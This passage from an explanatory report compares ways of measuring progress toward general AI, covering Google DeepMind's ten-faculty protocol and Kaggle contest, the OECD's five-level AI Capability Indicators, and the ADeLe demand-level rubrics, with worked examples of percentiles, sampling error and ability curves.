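| Perception | Recognising objects, understanding speech, reading |
| Generation | Producing text or speech, controlling a computer |
| Attention | Ignoring distractions, noticing an unexpected change |
| Learning | Forming concepts, learning a skill by practice or by watching |
| Memory | Keeping track of facts, events and things to do later |
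| Reasoning | Deduction, induction, analogy |
| Metacognition (awareness and control of one's own thinking) | Knowing one's limits, noticing errors, changing strategy |
| Executive functions | Planning, resisting habitual responses, switching between tasks |
| Problem solving (composite) | Unfamiliar puzzles, mathematics, everyday physical problems |
| Social cognition (composite) | Working out what others believe, cooperation, negotiation |

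Burnell and colleagues chose these faculties because research on people suggests that they matter for intelligent behaviour. That research includes experiments, brain imaging, computer models and studies of patients. For instance, people with amnesia can still learn and retain some skills, and the taxonomy lists memory for skills separately from memory for facts and events. This basis for choosing components is broader than that of CHC theory, which relies mainly on correlations between test scores.

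Burnell and colleagues describe the taxonomy as a starting point. They hypothesise that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties would fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do, but acknowledge that nobody has tested these links thoroughly. They also expect some human abilities to be irrelevant to machines, and machines to have abilities that people lack. Language models, for example, take in text directly, without seeing it. Burnell and colleagues list this as a form of perception and suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it on a page.

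Google DeepMind's ten-faculty framework doesn't include processing speed as a faculty, though speed is worth 10 points in the AGI Score, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. The framework instead calls for measuring speed alongside all ten faculties. It also excludes a system's propensities, such as its willingness to take risks, because these describe what the system tends to do rather than what it can do.

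The composite faculties overlap with the basic ones, much as the AGI Score's components do. Problem solving relies heavily on planning, which belongs to executive functions, so a system that plans badly may score low on both faculties.

### How the protocol would work

The protocol starts with a broad set of tests for each faculty. The tests should isolate particular abilities, vary in format, and include some tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI. The questions should be private, and an independent organisation should check both the tests and the results.

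Next, many people take the same tests under the same conditions, with the same instructions, examples and tools. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. On tasks such as programming, this group is easier to outperform than the skilled adults in the 2023 framework, so the same system could get a higher percentile.

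Finally, the evaluators combine the several test results for each faculty into one score and calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms. The paper leaves open how to combine the results. A simple average would do, but the authors think that item response theory, a family of statistical models that account for each question's difficulty, might give better estimates.

Hendrycks and colleagues ban external tools from their tests of long-term memory storage, whereas Burnell and colleagues want to evaluate the whole system, including any built-in tools. They argue that the model will become harder to separate from the software around it, and that people will use the two together anyway. But if a system can search the internet during a history test, its score no longer measures what it remembers. Giving the human participants the same search engine would make the comparison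 fairer, but the test still wouldn't measure memory. Burnell and colleagues conclude that evaluators will have to consider tool use test by test.

### What a profile would have to show

Burnell and colleagues do not set a pass mark for AGI. They describe three possible profiles and what each would suggest:

- If a system is below the human median in one or more faculties, it has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle in at least some real situations.
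- If it is above the median in all ten, it can match at least half of the sample and will probably do well in many real situations.
- If it is at the 99th percentile in all ten, it can match almost anyone in the sample. Even then, "further scrutiny would be required before drawing any conclusions", because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability.

They are firmer about what would count against a claim of general intelligence. They write that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty clearly cannot match the generality of human intelligence. They don't define "lags behind", but the first profile suggests they mean a score below the median. A single low score can therefore defeat the claim, even though ten very high scores would not be enough to establish it.

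The descriptions of the second and third profiles are also easy to misread. A system above the median in every faculty outperforms half of the sample in each one, but not necessarily the same half, so the share of people it outperforms in every faculty could be much smaller. If a system is at the 99th percentile in every faculty, a different 1% of people might outperform it in each, so as many as one person in ten could outperform it in at least one.

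### Sampling error in a human percentile

Suppose that 200 randomly chosen adults take a reasoning test with 80 questions, and an AI system outscores 124 of them. Its estimated percentile is 124 ÷ 200, or 62. Another 200 adults would probably give a slightly different figure. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance variation. If *p* is the share of people the system outscores and *n* is the number of people tested, the standard error is

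√(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*) = √(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.034,

or 3.4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from 55 to 69, so the system is very probably above the median.

On a memory test, the same system outscores 198 of the 200 adults, which puts it at the 99th percentile. The standard error is now √(0.99 × 0.01 ÷ 200), or about 0.7 percentage points. The estimate is less precise than this smaller error makes it look, because it depends on the two people who did better. The simple formula also works badly so close to the top, where adding two standard errors to 99 gives an impossible 100.4. An exact calculation gives a 95% interval from about 96.4 to 99.9, so the share of adults who could beat the system might be anywhere from 1 in 28 to 1 in 800. The evaluators would have to test about 2,500 people to reduce the standard error to 0.2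 points.

Requiring the 99th percentile in all ten faculties compounds the problem. If a system's true position is exactly the 99th percentile in each, the chance that no more than two people in a sample of 200 outscore it in a given faculty is about 68%. With a new sample for each faculty, the system would reach the 99th percentile in all ten only about 2% of the time. Using the same people throughout would probably raise that figure, because the errors would tend to go in the same direction.

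Burnell and colleagues ask evaluators to report uncertainty, and they name at least three sources of it: poor or unvaried tasks, tests that measure something other than the intended faculty, and the randomness of AI systems' answers. They do not list sampling error in the human results, but they raise a related problem in a footnote, where they consider requiring a system to equal the highest human score in every faculty and point out that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. Even if a system beat all 200 people, up to about 1.5% of adults might still be able to beat it.

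Randomness in a system's answers can also matter more near the top. If the system scored 77 out of 80 on the memory test and four people scored between 74 and 76, scoring 73 on a second run would put six people ahead of it instead of two. Its percentile would fall from 99 to 97 with the same human sample.

### What the Kaggle contest produced

Burnell and colleagues considered existing benchmarks insufficient for the protocol, partly because many are public. They found the largest gaps in areas such as learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) therefore announced a contest on Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, to design tests for these four faculties and executive functions. The prizes totaled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the top two entries per faculty and $25,000 for each of the four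 best overall. Entrants could submit tests from 17 March to 16 April 2026, and Google planned to announce the results on 1 June.

GAUGE, a test of metacognition, won one of the four grand prizes, according to Eros Innovation's *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026). The test measures how accurately a model judges its own confidence and whether it declines to answer when it is unsure. A model that admits doubt but answers anyway can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. The company's researchers tested eight models on mathematics, logic and factual knowledge. Their announcement includes no human results, so it does not place any of the models on a human distribution.

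Turn Bench, which won a prize for executive functions, consists of simple games whose conditions change partway through. One of its designers describes it in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* (zxsimon). In the farm games, a player either gathers resources each turn or spends several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. After the goal changes, the player may have to abandon the farm. In one game, Claude Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, identified building the farm as a mistake but kept building it. In the battle games, a player must discover which creatures are strong against which others, and in one version these strengths later reverse.

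Five people tried the games, and all found the battle games trivial. This suggests that the models did not fail because the games were too hard, but five people are far too few to estimate a percentile reliably. If a system outscored three of them, its estimated percentile would be 60, with a standard error of about 22 points. zxsimon also questions how far the scores generalise, since a different prompt might bring out better play and the games are unlike the work people give AI systems.

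The judging also drew criticism. nocode.tech, a website about software tools, reported complaints on the forum Hacker News that another prize-winning entry was obviously AI-generated. An AI-generated entry could still be a good test, but the complaints are a reason to want the independent checks that the protocol requires.

Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a complete profile of any real system. The three profiles in the March paper describe hypothetical systems, and the contest covered only half of the faculties. *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* introduces a separate Google benchmark, released on Kaggle, of 544 elementary questions with text and images. The benchmark measures whether models answer the questions correctly every time, including when the wording changes slightly. The announcement includes neither human percentiles nor scores for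 the ten faculties.

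## How do the OECD's five-level scales use expert judgement?

Google DeepMind's protocol would give people and machines the same tests, but the OECD lacked suitable tests for many of the abilities it wanted to rate in AI. It therefore asked experts to describe five levels of each ability and to judge which description fitted the best existing systems. It published the resulting AI Capability Indicators in June 2025, after five years of work, as a beta version it expected to revise. According to the OECD, 32 experts wrote the technical chapters and another 25 reviewed them.

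The intended readers are policymakers. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* points out that they learn little about which jobs OpenAI's o1 model could do from its score of 0.893 on the MMLU-Pro benchmark. A written description of what a system can do is easier to compare with a job or a school curriculum.

Six of the nine scales cover mainly mental and social abilities: problem solving; language; creativity; social interaction; metacognition and critical thinking; and knowledge, learning and memory. The other three cover vision, manipulation (handling objects) and robotic intelligence (acting independently in the physical world), so the OECD's scales include bodily skills, unlike the AGI Score and Google DeepMind's taxonomy. On each scale, level 1 represents problems that AI researchers solved long ago, and level 5 represents a system that can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. The OECD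 reports the nine levels side by side without adding them up. Its technical report also contains a draft scale for consciousness, which the OECD left out of the beta version.

### Problem solving, level by level

The AI researcher Kenneth Forbus and the psychologist Patrick Kyllonen wrote the problem-solving scale. The table paraphrases their descriptions of the five levels. The examples about a hospital's staff rota do not come from the OECD.

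| Level | What a system can do | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solve a problem that someone has stated in precise terms, such as equations or logical constraints | Find a rota that satisfies a list of rules |
| 2 | Solve a problem stated in a field's standard concepts, combining calculation with reasoning about space, time and change | Predict how a shortage of nurses on one ward will affect the others over a week |
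| 3 | Turn an everyday description into a structured problem and solve it; reason about intentions and ethics when the question is explicit | Draw up a fair rota from a manager's rambling email |
| 4 | Observe a complex social setting, identify what needs solving and develop an approach; learn from experience | Notice that the rota is causing resentment and find a remedy |
| 5 | Solve unstructured problems that span several fields, involve complex relationships and affect one another | Settle a dispute over the rota that involves employment law, patient safety and bullying |

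Higher levels mainly require a system to work out more of the problem for itself. Level 4 also requires social skill, so a system that did original mathematics but misunderstood people would probably stay at level 3.

To support the scale, Forbus and Kyllonen identified AI benchmarks for each level, human tests that researchers could adapt, and example systems where any existed. But their explanation of the rating cites types of system, not test scores. They place symbolic programs, which apply explicit rules to precisely stated problems, at level 2 because these programs outperform people at tasks such as logistics planning. However, the description of level 1 mentions planning and scheduling, and the commentary gives no reason for placing these programs higher.

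Language models were harder to place because they could handle problems in everyday language, a level 3 skill, but the OECD judged them brittle and closer to level 1 in the kinds of problems they could solve. The experts thought this was still true of a preview of o1, an early "reasoning" model from late 2024. They left later reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, to the next edition. Their verdict is probably out of date, since GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and 7 out of 10 for reasoning on the AGI Score a year later.

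Readers may also disagree about what a level includes. The OECD illustrates level 3, the midpoint of the scale, with a system that detects an epidemic in scattered data, coordinates experiments in dozens of robotic laboratories and proposes a treatment. Detecting the epidemic could count as identifying a problem that nobody has stated, which the table places at level 4, although the description there concerns social problems, not scientific ones.

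### The ratings of November 2024

The experts finalised all nine ratings in November 2024. Four were at level 3 and five at level 2.

| Scale | Level | Systems behind the rating | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Language models such as GPT-4o | Benchmarks for half of about 40 types of task |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o; Sony's robot dog AIBO | Few benchmarks; analysis of well-known systems |
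| Problem solving | 2 | Symbolic programs | Benchmarks, human tests and example systems |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, which plays board games | No comprehensive benchmark; example systems |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Language models | Three specialised benchmarks, compared with general ones |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models | Analysis of how the systems work |
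| Vision | 3 | Specialised vision systems | 120 applications; judgements of 32 component abilities |
| Manipulation | 2 | Factory robot arms | 11 benchmark tasks at the lower levels |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots, industrial automation | Few benchmarks; literature, workshops and interviews |

The experts looked for the highest level that any AI had reached reliably on each scale, so the profile combines the strengths of language models, board-game programs and factory robots, and no single system matches it. The AGI Score, by contrast, grades one model at a time. The creativity rating shows how narrow the leading system on a scale can be. The examples for level 3 include winning a video game by an unexpected strategy, arguing a point successfully in a political debate and composing an art installation. AlphaZero's surprising play resembles the first example, but it could not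 attempt the other two. The OECD's overview put language models at level 2 for creativity.

The evidence is also much stronger on some scales than on others. For vision, the experts sampled 120 applications from a database of more than 600 and found half at level 2, many at levels 1 and 3, three at level 4 and none at level 5. They then judged 32 component abilities, such as detecting motion, using the research literature, a survey of computer scientists and answers from ChatGPT. Both sets of evidence suggested that level 3 was the highest level with robust performance. For knowledge, learning and memory, the experts examined what each system's design allowed it to store, retrieve and learn, but didn't measure how well it did so. That scale also combines abilities that the AGI Score separates, so a single level would hide the difference between GPT-5's 9 out of 10 for general knowledge and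 its zero for long-term memory storage.

The rule for awarding a level is also not entirely clear. In its overview, the OECD says that a system must "consistently and reliably possess most aspects" of the level's description, but in its methods chapter it says that AI at a given level can reproduce all aspects of the ability up to that level. This difference affects the language rating. The experts placed language models on the border between levels 2 and 3 because the models hallucinated, reasoned poorly and could not learn as they went along. They awarded level 3 because the models met most of the other requirements. If the experts had required every aspect, the rating would have been 2.

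### Why every rating is 2 or 3

The OECD acknowledges that the narrow range of ratings is an "indirect consequence of our approach to constructing the inaugural scales". The experts described the main steps in AI's development towards full human ability. They generally put the steps already achieved at the lower levels and those still to come at levels 4 and 5, so current systems were almost certain to be rated near the middle.

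The ratings still reflect a real judgement that AI had not reliably achieved what the upper levels describe. They support the OECD's statement that AI was behind people on every scale, but they do not measure how far behind. A rating of 3 out of 5 does not mean that AI has covered 60% of the distance, and a 3 for language and a 2 for manipulation do not establish that language is closer to the human level. If the manipulation scale had divided past progress in robotics into three levels instead of two, the same robots could have been rated 3.

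A second round of ratings could be more informative if the level descriptions stayed the same. If problem solving then moved from level 2 to level 4, readers would know which new abilities the experts thought AI had gained. The OECD expects its framework to remain stable because human abilities change slowly. But it also plans to refine the scales, and if each edition spread past and future progress across the levels again, AI's ratings could stay in the middle indefinitely.

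### What the peer review found

In late 2024, reviewers from AI, psychology and education assessed either the whole framework or individual scales. The OECD reports several limitations from the review, including missing abilities, overlapping scales, inconsistent use of benchmarks and a lack of formal tests for social interaction and creativity. Expert judgement filled the gaps in testing, including at the higher levels, where solid measurements were often unavailable.

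The overlap between the scales affects the ratings. The social interaction scale covers language, problem solving and having a body, so GPT-4o's lack of a body counted against it there. The higher levels of the problem-solving scale also require social understanding, so one weakness can lower two ratings.

Another limitation is that the scales compare AI with different groups of people. On the creativity scale, level 4 matches the general population, while level 5 requires work equal to that of the world's best creators, such as an internationally bestselling memoir. On the manipulation scale, level 5 means matching a skilled person. Almost no human would reach level 5 on all nine scales, just as few graduates could score 100% on the AGI Score. This complicates the OECD's suggestion that level 5 on every scale could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence.

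The scales are also inconsistent about how hard it will be to stop language models from making things up. The knowledge scale puts a solution at level 5, and the language scale puts critical thinking there too, but the metacognition scale puts systems' ability to evaluate their own knowledge critically at level 3. The OECD attributes this inconsistency to different views among its experts and says future versions may need to harmonise the scales.

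Some of the example tasks are confusing as well. On the metacognition scale, a level 1 task is to cook a creamy soup for lactose-intolerant guests and tell the user how long it will take. A level 5 task is to find a computer file whose name refers to an eclipse and email it to someone. The scale is meant to rate how much a task requires a system to monitor its own thinking, regardless of how hard the task is in other ways, but most readers would probably expect the soup task to be harder.

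### Plans for 2026

The OECD planned to update the ratings at the start of 2026, launch a monthly survey of experts that year, and hold a workshop on which levels needed new tests or competitions. Test development would follow in 2027. Alongside the 2025 report, it also opened an online repository where researchers could submit benchmarks for the scales.

The OECD does not appear to have published revised ratings, results from the workshop or survey, or an account of what the repository has collected. In June 2026, its project page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, included a new measure of how AI might affect occupations but no changes to the nine levels. The published ratings are therefore almost two years old.

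### From levels to occupations

*The OECD AI exposure measure* (OECD, 2026) compares AI's abilities on the nine scales with those that each occupation requires and summarises the difference in an AI Capability Gap index. A smaller gap means that the occupation is potentially more exposed to AI. The gaps are smallest for routine information processing and administrative work, and largest for occupations that depend on judgement in context, understanding other people and taking responsibility.

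For example, one of a teacher's tasks is to adapt lessons to students' needs and interests. In its 2025 report, the OECD tentatively estimated that this requires level 5 in language, level 5 in social interaction and level 4 in problem solving. The 2024 ratings for AI were 3, 2 and 2, so the gaps are 2, 3 and 2 levels.

Adding or averaging these gaps assumes that every step is the same size, both within a scale and between scales. The OECD orders its levels by difficulty and separates them by differences in kind, which does not establish that the steps are equal. Suppose one task needs level 5 in social interaction, three levels above AI's, and has no other gap. A second task needs one more level than AI has in each of language, social interaction and problem solving. Both have a total gap of 3. If the step from level 4 to level 5 is twice as large as the others, the first task's gap becomes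 4 and the two totals are no longer equal.

A gap of zero requires a weaker assumption, because an evaluator only has to know that AI's level is at least as high as the job's on every scale, not how large the steps are. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* reports that the gap for office and administrative support workers has "effectively closed", and treats this as a sign that they face displacement now. The OECD is more cautious, because the effects also depend on adoption, regulation, how employers organise work and what society chooses.

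A job could show a gap of zero on every scale even if no single system could do it. A warehouse clerk, for example, may need to read an order, recognise a damaged box and move it, and the best AI for each task may be a different system. The OECD warns that developers may struggle to combine narrow abilities into a system that performs well in general.

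## Can a scale be anchored in what tasks demand?

The OECD's comparison of AI with occupations requires judging both how much of each ability a job demands and how much of it AI has. In ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", a rater judges only how much of each ability a test question demands. A system's level then follows from which questions it answers correctly, as in the Reasoning column of the toy rubric.

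Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced the method in March 2025 in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. The team included José Hernández-Orallo, who had called for ability-oriented evaluation in 2016, and Patrick Kyllonen, who co-wrote the OECD's problem-solving scale. The team wanted scores that would predict results on individual questions, which an average cannot do. For example, DeepSeek's R1 model scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, but a prediction based on that figure alone would give R1 the same chance of success on the easiest question as on the hardest.

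### Eighteen demands and a guessing rate

The method has 19 dimensions in three groups.

| Group | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Primordial (11) | Attention and scanning; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows; modelling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial and physical reasoning |
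| Knowledge (5) | Applied sciences; formal sciences; natural sciences; social sciences and humanities; everyday knowledge |
| Extraneous (3) | Atypicality; volume; unguessability |

"Primordial" is the paper's term for general cognitive abilities. Eighteen of the 19 dimensions are demand scales. The other, unguessability, is the percentage chance that a guess is wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

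The extraneous dimensions cover features that change a question's difficulty without changing the ability it requires. Atypicality rates how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books or on the internet, since a system may have memorised a common one. Volume rates how long a fully competent person would need to answer the question. Ten easy sums marked all-or-nothing are harder to get right than one but require no more quantitative ability.

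Zhou and colleagues adapted the primordial scales from an earlier list of 14 capabilities, which drew on human psychology, animal cognition and AI research. They left out seeing and hearing because their questions are all text, and split some broad capabilities into narrower ones. They also consider working memory and processing speed uninformative about machines, although each is worth 10 points in the AGI Score.

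### What a step on the scale means

Each of the 18 rubrics describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high) and anchors each level with three example questions. In the Sally-Anne test, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this task might be level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

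The levels are spaced by how many people could answer a question correctly. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10 should be able to answer a level 2 question, one in 100 a level 3 question, and one in 1,000 a level 4 question. The knowledge scales came first, and their five levels correspond roughly to elementary, middle, high-school, undergraduate and graduate education. The other scales then followed the same rule, so that a level 3 in logic would be comparable with a level 3 in chemistry.

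The rule gives each step a clear meaning, but the paper reports no trials in which people attempted the questions to check it. The paper's own example, the Sally-Anne test, also fits the rule badly. Most children pass the test by about the age of five, so it can't be a task that only one person in 1,000 gets right.

Zhou and colleagues also want ratios to be meaningful, so that level 6 would be twice as demanding as level 3. That doesn't follow from the rule of thumb, because doubling the level from 1 to 2 makes people who succeed ten times rarer, while doubling it from 3 to 6 makes them a thousand times rarer. The order of the levels is easier to defend than the claim about ratios.

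People are still part of the definition, then, but a question's demand level, unlike a percentile, does not depend on whom the evaluators recruit.

### GPT-4o as the rater

The ADeLe battery contains 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, mostly from papers at AI conferences in 2024. Rating them all on 18 scales takes 289,944 judgements. People needed 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on a single scale, so Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o instead. For each rating, the model received the rubric and the question, reasoned step by step, and chose a whole number from 0 to 5.

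To check these ratings, five people rated 900 questions, 50 for each scale, with three people rating each one. They discussed any question on which their ratings differed by two or more levels and settled the rest by majority vote. Agreement between this panel and GPT-4o averaged 0.86 on the r_WG index, where 1 means identical ratings and researchers usually accept 0.7 or higher. Before discussion, the people had agreed with one another slightly less, at 0.83.

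All five raters had co-written the paper, so the result doesn't show that outsiders would read the rubrics the same way. Some of the agreement was also easy to reach. In the *Nature* version of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026), the panel and GPT-4o both gave 29 of the 50 questions a zero on the spatial scale. Agreeing that a history question needs no spatial reasoning is much easier than agreeing whether an engineering question needs level 3 or 4.

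GPT-4o was also one of the models under test, so it might have rated questions as hard because it had trouble answering them. The *Nature* supplement reports almost no relation, on average, between GPT-4o's disagreements with the panel and its own wrong answers. DeepSeek-V3, a model from another company, agreed with the panel nearly as well, at 0.83, and its ratings predicted success about as accurately. The results therefore do not depend on one rater, although two language models could make the same rating errors.

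GPT-4o's second role, which was checked less, was to screen the original 21,996 questions for wrong answer keys, subjectivity and ambiguity. The questions with the worst marks were dropped. A computer scientist reviewed 50 questions whose keys GPT-4o had marked as surely wrong, and agreed in 32% of cases, disagreed in 6% and couldn't tell in the remaining 62%. Some of the discarded questions may have had correct keys but been too hard for GPT-4o. If so, the screening made the battery easier for GPT-4o and similar models.

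### From success rates to an ability score

A characteristic curve plots a system's success rate against the demand level of the questions. Suppose that a system has these invented success rates on questions that require knowledge of natural science:

| Demand level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 95% | 88% | 73% | 50% | 27% |

An evaluator fits an S-shaped logistic curve to these points:

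success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*a*(*l* − *b*))),

where *l* is the demand level, *a* is the steepness of the curve and *b* is the level at which the system succeeds half the time. Here *a* = 1 and *b* = 4 fit all five points, so the system's ability is 4. That means it gets half of the level 4 questions right, not all of them.

If the test has 100 questions at each level, the system's average score is 67%. Adding 400 more level 5 questions of the same kind would lower the average to 49% but would not change the success rate at each level or the ability score. Zhou and colleagues make the same point with a real model, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, which answered 62% of the natural-science questions correctly and had an ability score of 4.3. Repeating the hardest questions would lower its average to below 40% without changing its ability score.

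Most questions require several abilities at once, so the evaluator has to decide which results count towards which curve. Results for level 3 of natural science come only from questions that are at level 3 on that scale and no higher on any other. This removes questions that a system probably failed for some other reason, but a question at level 3 for both science and logic still counts towards both curves, so a system that fails it through poor logic also scores lower in science.

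The final score is the area under the curve from level 0, not the 50% point. The two are nearly equal for the system in the table, whose area is 4.02, but they can differ greatly when the curve is flat. If the success rate fell only from 65% at level 1 to 45% at level 5, the 50% point would still be 4, but the area would be about 5.9. A reader who took 5.9 to be the level at which the system succeeds half the time would overestimate the system.

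Scores above 5 also depend on an assumption, because the ratings stop at 5+. An artificial point at level 20, where success is assumed to fall to zero, fixes the far end of every curve and has half of the total weight in the fit. The assumption is reasonable, but it means the highest scores are extrapolations.

### What the profiles showed about models and benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 language models: six from OpenAI, five Llama models, and four small models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of R1. Larger models scored higher on the knowledge scales. Models trained to reason step by step, such as OpenAI's o1, did better on logical and quantitative reasoning, as expected. They also did better on identifying relevant information and on modelling other minds, though the result for modelling other minds is tentative because it is based on only about 300 questions. In both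 the Llama and DeepSeek families, the largest model scored only slightly higher than the second largest.

All 15 models are now old, the newest dating from January 2025. The benchmark ratings may last longer, because they describe the questions rather than the models. Zhou and colleagues looked for two faults in each benchmark. Low specificity means that the questions also require abilities the benchmark isn't supposed to measure. A Chinese civil service examination, for example, is meant to test logical reasoning, but its questions make considerable demands on nearly every other scale. Low sensitivity means that the questions cover too narrow a range of levels to separate weak systems from strong ones. Three benchmarks of reasoning about time had this problem.

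Most questions in the battery had a demand of zero for modelling other minds and for spatial reasoning. An average score over many popular benchmarks therefore contains very little information about either ability, however many questions it includes.

Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) says the study resolves the debate over whether AI can reason, because the contradictory claims came from tests with very different demand levels. Different demand levels can explain why a model passes one reasoning test and fails another, but they do not show whether it passes the easier test by reasoning or by some shortcut.

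### Predicting success on a single question

If the ratings capture what makes questions hard, they should help predict which ones a model will get wrong. For each of the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, a standard machine-learning method, to predict the model's result on each question from its 19 ratings. They compared it with two predictors that used the question's wording instead. One was a random forest given the average of the words' embeddings, or numerical codes, and the other was a small Llama model fine-tuned for the task on the full text.

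The table gives each predictor's chance of ranking a question that the model got right above one that it got wrong. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Predicting from a model's average score alone would give 0.5, because every question would get the same probability. The figures are averages over the 15 models, with more weight for the more accurate ones.

| Questions to predict | 19 ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
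|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

"New" here means new to the predictor. The benchmarks were public, so the language models may have been trained on some of the questions.

On familiar tasks, the ratings did no better than the fine-tuned model at ranking questions, but the predictor that used them trained much faster. Once GPT-4o had rated the battery, training took 4 seconds, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned model. On unfamiliar benchmarks, where forecasts are most useful, the ratings did clearly better. Their probabilities were also more accurate. On new benchmarks, predicted and actual success rates differed by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model.

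The ratings' advantage over the fine-tuned model was much smaller for o1, the strongest model. On new benchmarks, the ratings scored 0.826 for GPT-4o and the fine-tuned model scored 0.740, but for o1 the scores were 0.710 and 0.704. Zhou and colleagues blame a shortage of very hard questions and gaps in the combinations of demands that the battery covers. If they are right, the predictions for today's much more capable models would be poor until someone added harder questions.

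### How much do the predictions prove?

The random forest learns from a model's past results which combinations of demands are associated with failure. It never uses the ability scores, so its success is evidence for the question ratings and only indirectly for the ability profiles.

Zhou and colleagues test the profiles more directly with a formula. For each scale, they subtract the question's demand from the system's ability and convert the difference into a probability with a logistic curve. An ability of 4 against a demand of 2 gives 0.88, and swapping the two values gives 0.12. They then combine the 18 probabilities and the chance of a lucky guess into one forecast. The best version scored 0.757 on the battery that had supplied the ability scores, compared with 0.839 for the random forest on familiar tasks. Its probabilities were off by about 11 percentage points on average, compared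 with 1 for the random forest. The profile is a useful summary, but it predicts results on individual questions much less accurately than the headline results suggest.

Much simpler ratings also predict success fairly well. A single GPT-4o rating of each question's difficulty, from 1 to 5, scored 0.729 on familiar tasks and about 0.70 on new benchmarks. For the two largest DeepSeek models, it predicted success on new benchmarks slightly better than all 19 ratings together. The three extraneous dimensions alone scored 0.742 on familiar tasks, which the paper treats as a warning that current benchmarks reward memory and guessing. With only six of the 19 dimensions, the random forest scored 0.742 on new benchmarks, almost the same as with the full set.

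Despite these comparisons, the other scales are still useful, because a single difficulty rating can't show whether a model failed through lack of knowledge or poor logic, and different scales mattered most for different families of models. But good predictions don't establish that the 18 scales measure 18 separate abilities, since a handful of them would have predicted nearly as well.

Zhou and colleagues' choice of dimensions has also been tested only against weak alternatives. Their scales beat Bloom's taxonomy, which sorts classroom questions into six levels of learning, and a list of six common uses of chatbots. Both alternatives scored 0.659 on familiar tasks. Neither is a detailed list of mental abilities, so another list of that kind might do as well as theirs or better. The researchers say their list is not definitive and invite others to extend it.

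### Correlated demands and machine difficulties

Questions that require a lot of one ability often require a lot of another. In the battery, the scale for learning and abstraction correlates above 0.8 with two other scales. Zhou and colleagues argue that two demands are redundant only if nobody could write a question that is high on one and low on the other. By that test, a high correlation may just reflect the benchmarks they chose.

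That defends the definitions well, but not the scores. If hard abstraction questions nearly always require critical thinking too, the results cannot show which ability a failing system lacks. Zhou and colleagues' claim that ability scores do not depend on the mix of questions also needs qualifying. In the earlier example, the extra level 5 science questions did not change the score because they were of the same kind as the others. If they had also required level 5 logic, the success rate at that level could have fallen and lowered the science score. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in the *Nature* supplement that their way of selecting questions makes the curves depend on how demands correlate in the battery. They recommend writing questions that each have only a few demands.

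The features that make questions hard for people seem to make them hard for machines on some scales more than others. On 17 of the 18 scales, systems failed more often as the level of the demand rose, counting only questions in which no other demand was higher. Spatial and physical reasoning was the exception, and the relation was weak for social science, everyday knowledge and modelling other minds. The paper's explanation is that there were few suitable questions for these scales. The results could equally mean that those rubrics describe what is hard for people, and the battery can't show which explanation is right.

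The ratings miss some things that cause AI systems to fail. Rewording a question can make a system get it wrong, for example, but a rater would give both versions the same levels. GPT-4o also correctly answered some questions that both it and the panel had rated level 5, including one about how to properly serve court papers on a university. Zhou and colleagues conclude that either both raters were wrong or something outside the rated dimensions affected the result.

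### Extending the scales

Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric for each scale to make room for stronger systems. It would divide the questions now rated 5+ into levels from 5 to 10+. Existing ratings below 5 would stay the same, so old and new scores would remain comparable. But if the OECD redrew its levels, its old and new ratings would no longer be comparable.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to propensities, which Google DeepMind's taxonomy leaves out. More ability never hurts performance, but a propensity, such as risk-taking, can be too strong or too weak. In a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, the second option is worth the most on average, at $15. An overcautious system takes the $10, and a reckless one tries for the $500. The raters therefore give each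 task a range of suitable propensities instead of a single demand level, and the predicted chance of success drops outside that range.

The researchers tested four propensities, including risk aversion and the tendency to answer questions beyond one's knowledge. Scores from one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and propensities and abilities together predicted success better than either did alone. Several of the researchers also worked on ADeLe, so the study widens the method's scope but is not an independent test of it.

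## How do the rubrics compare with CHC theory, and how well supported is the theory?

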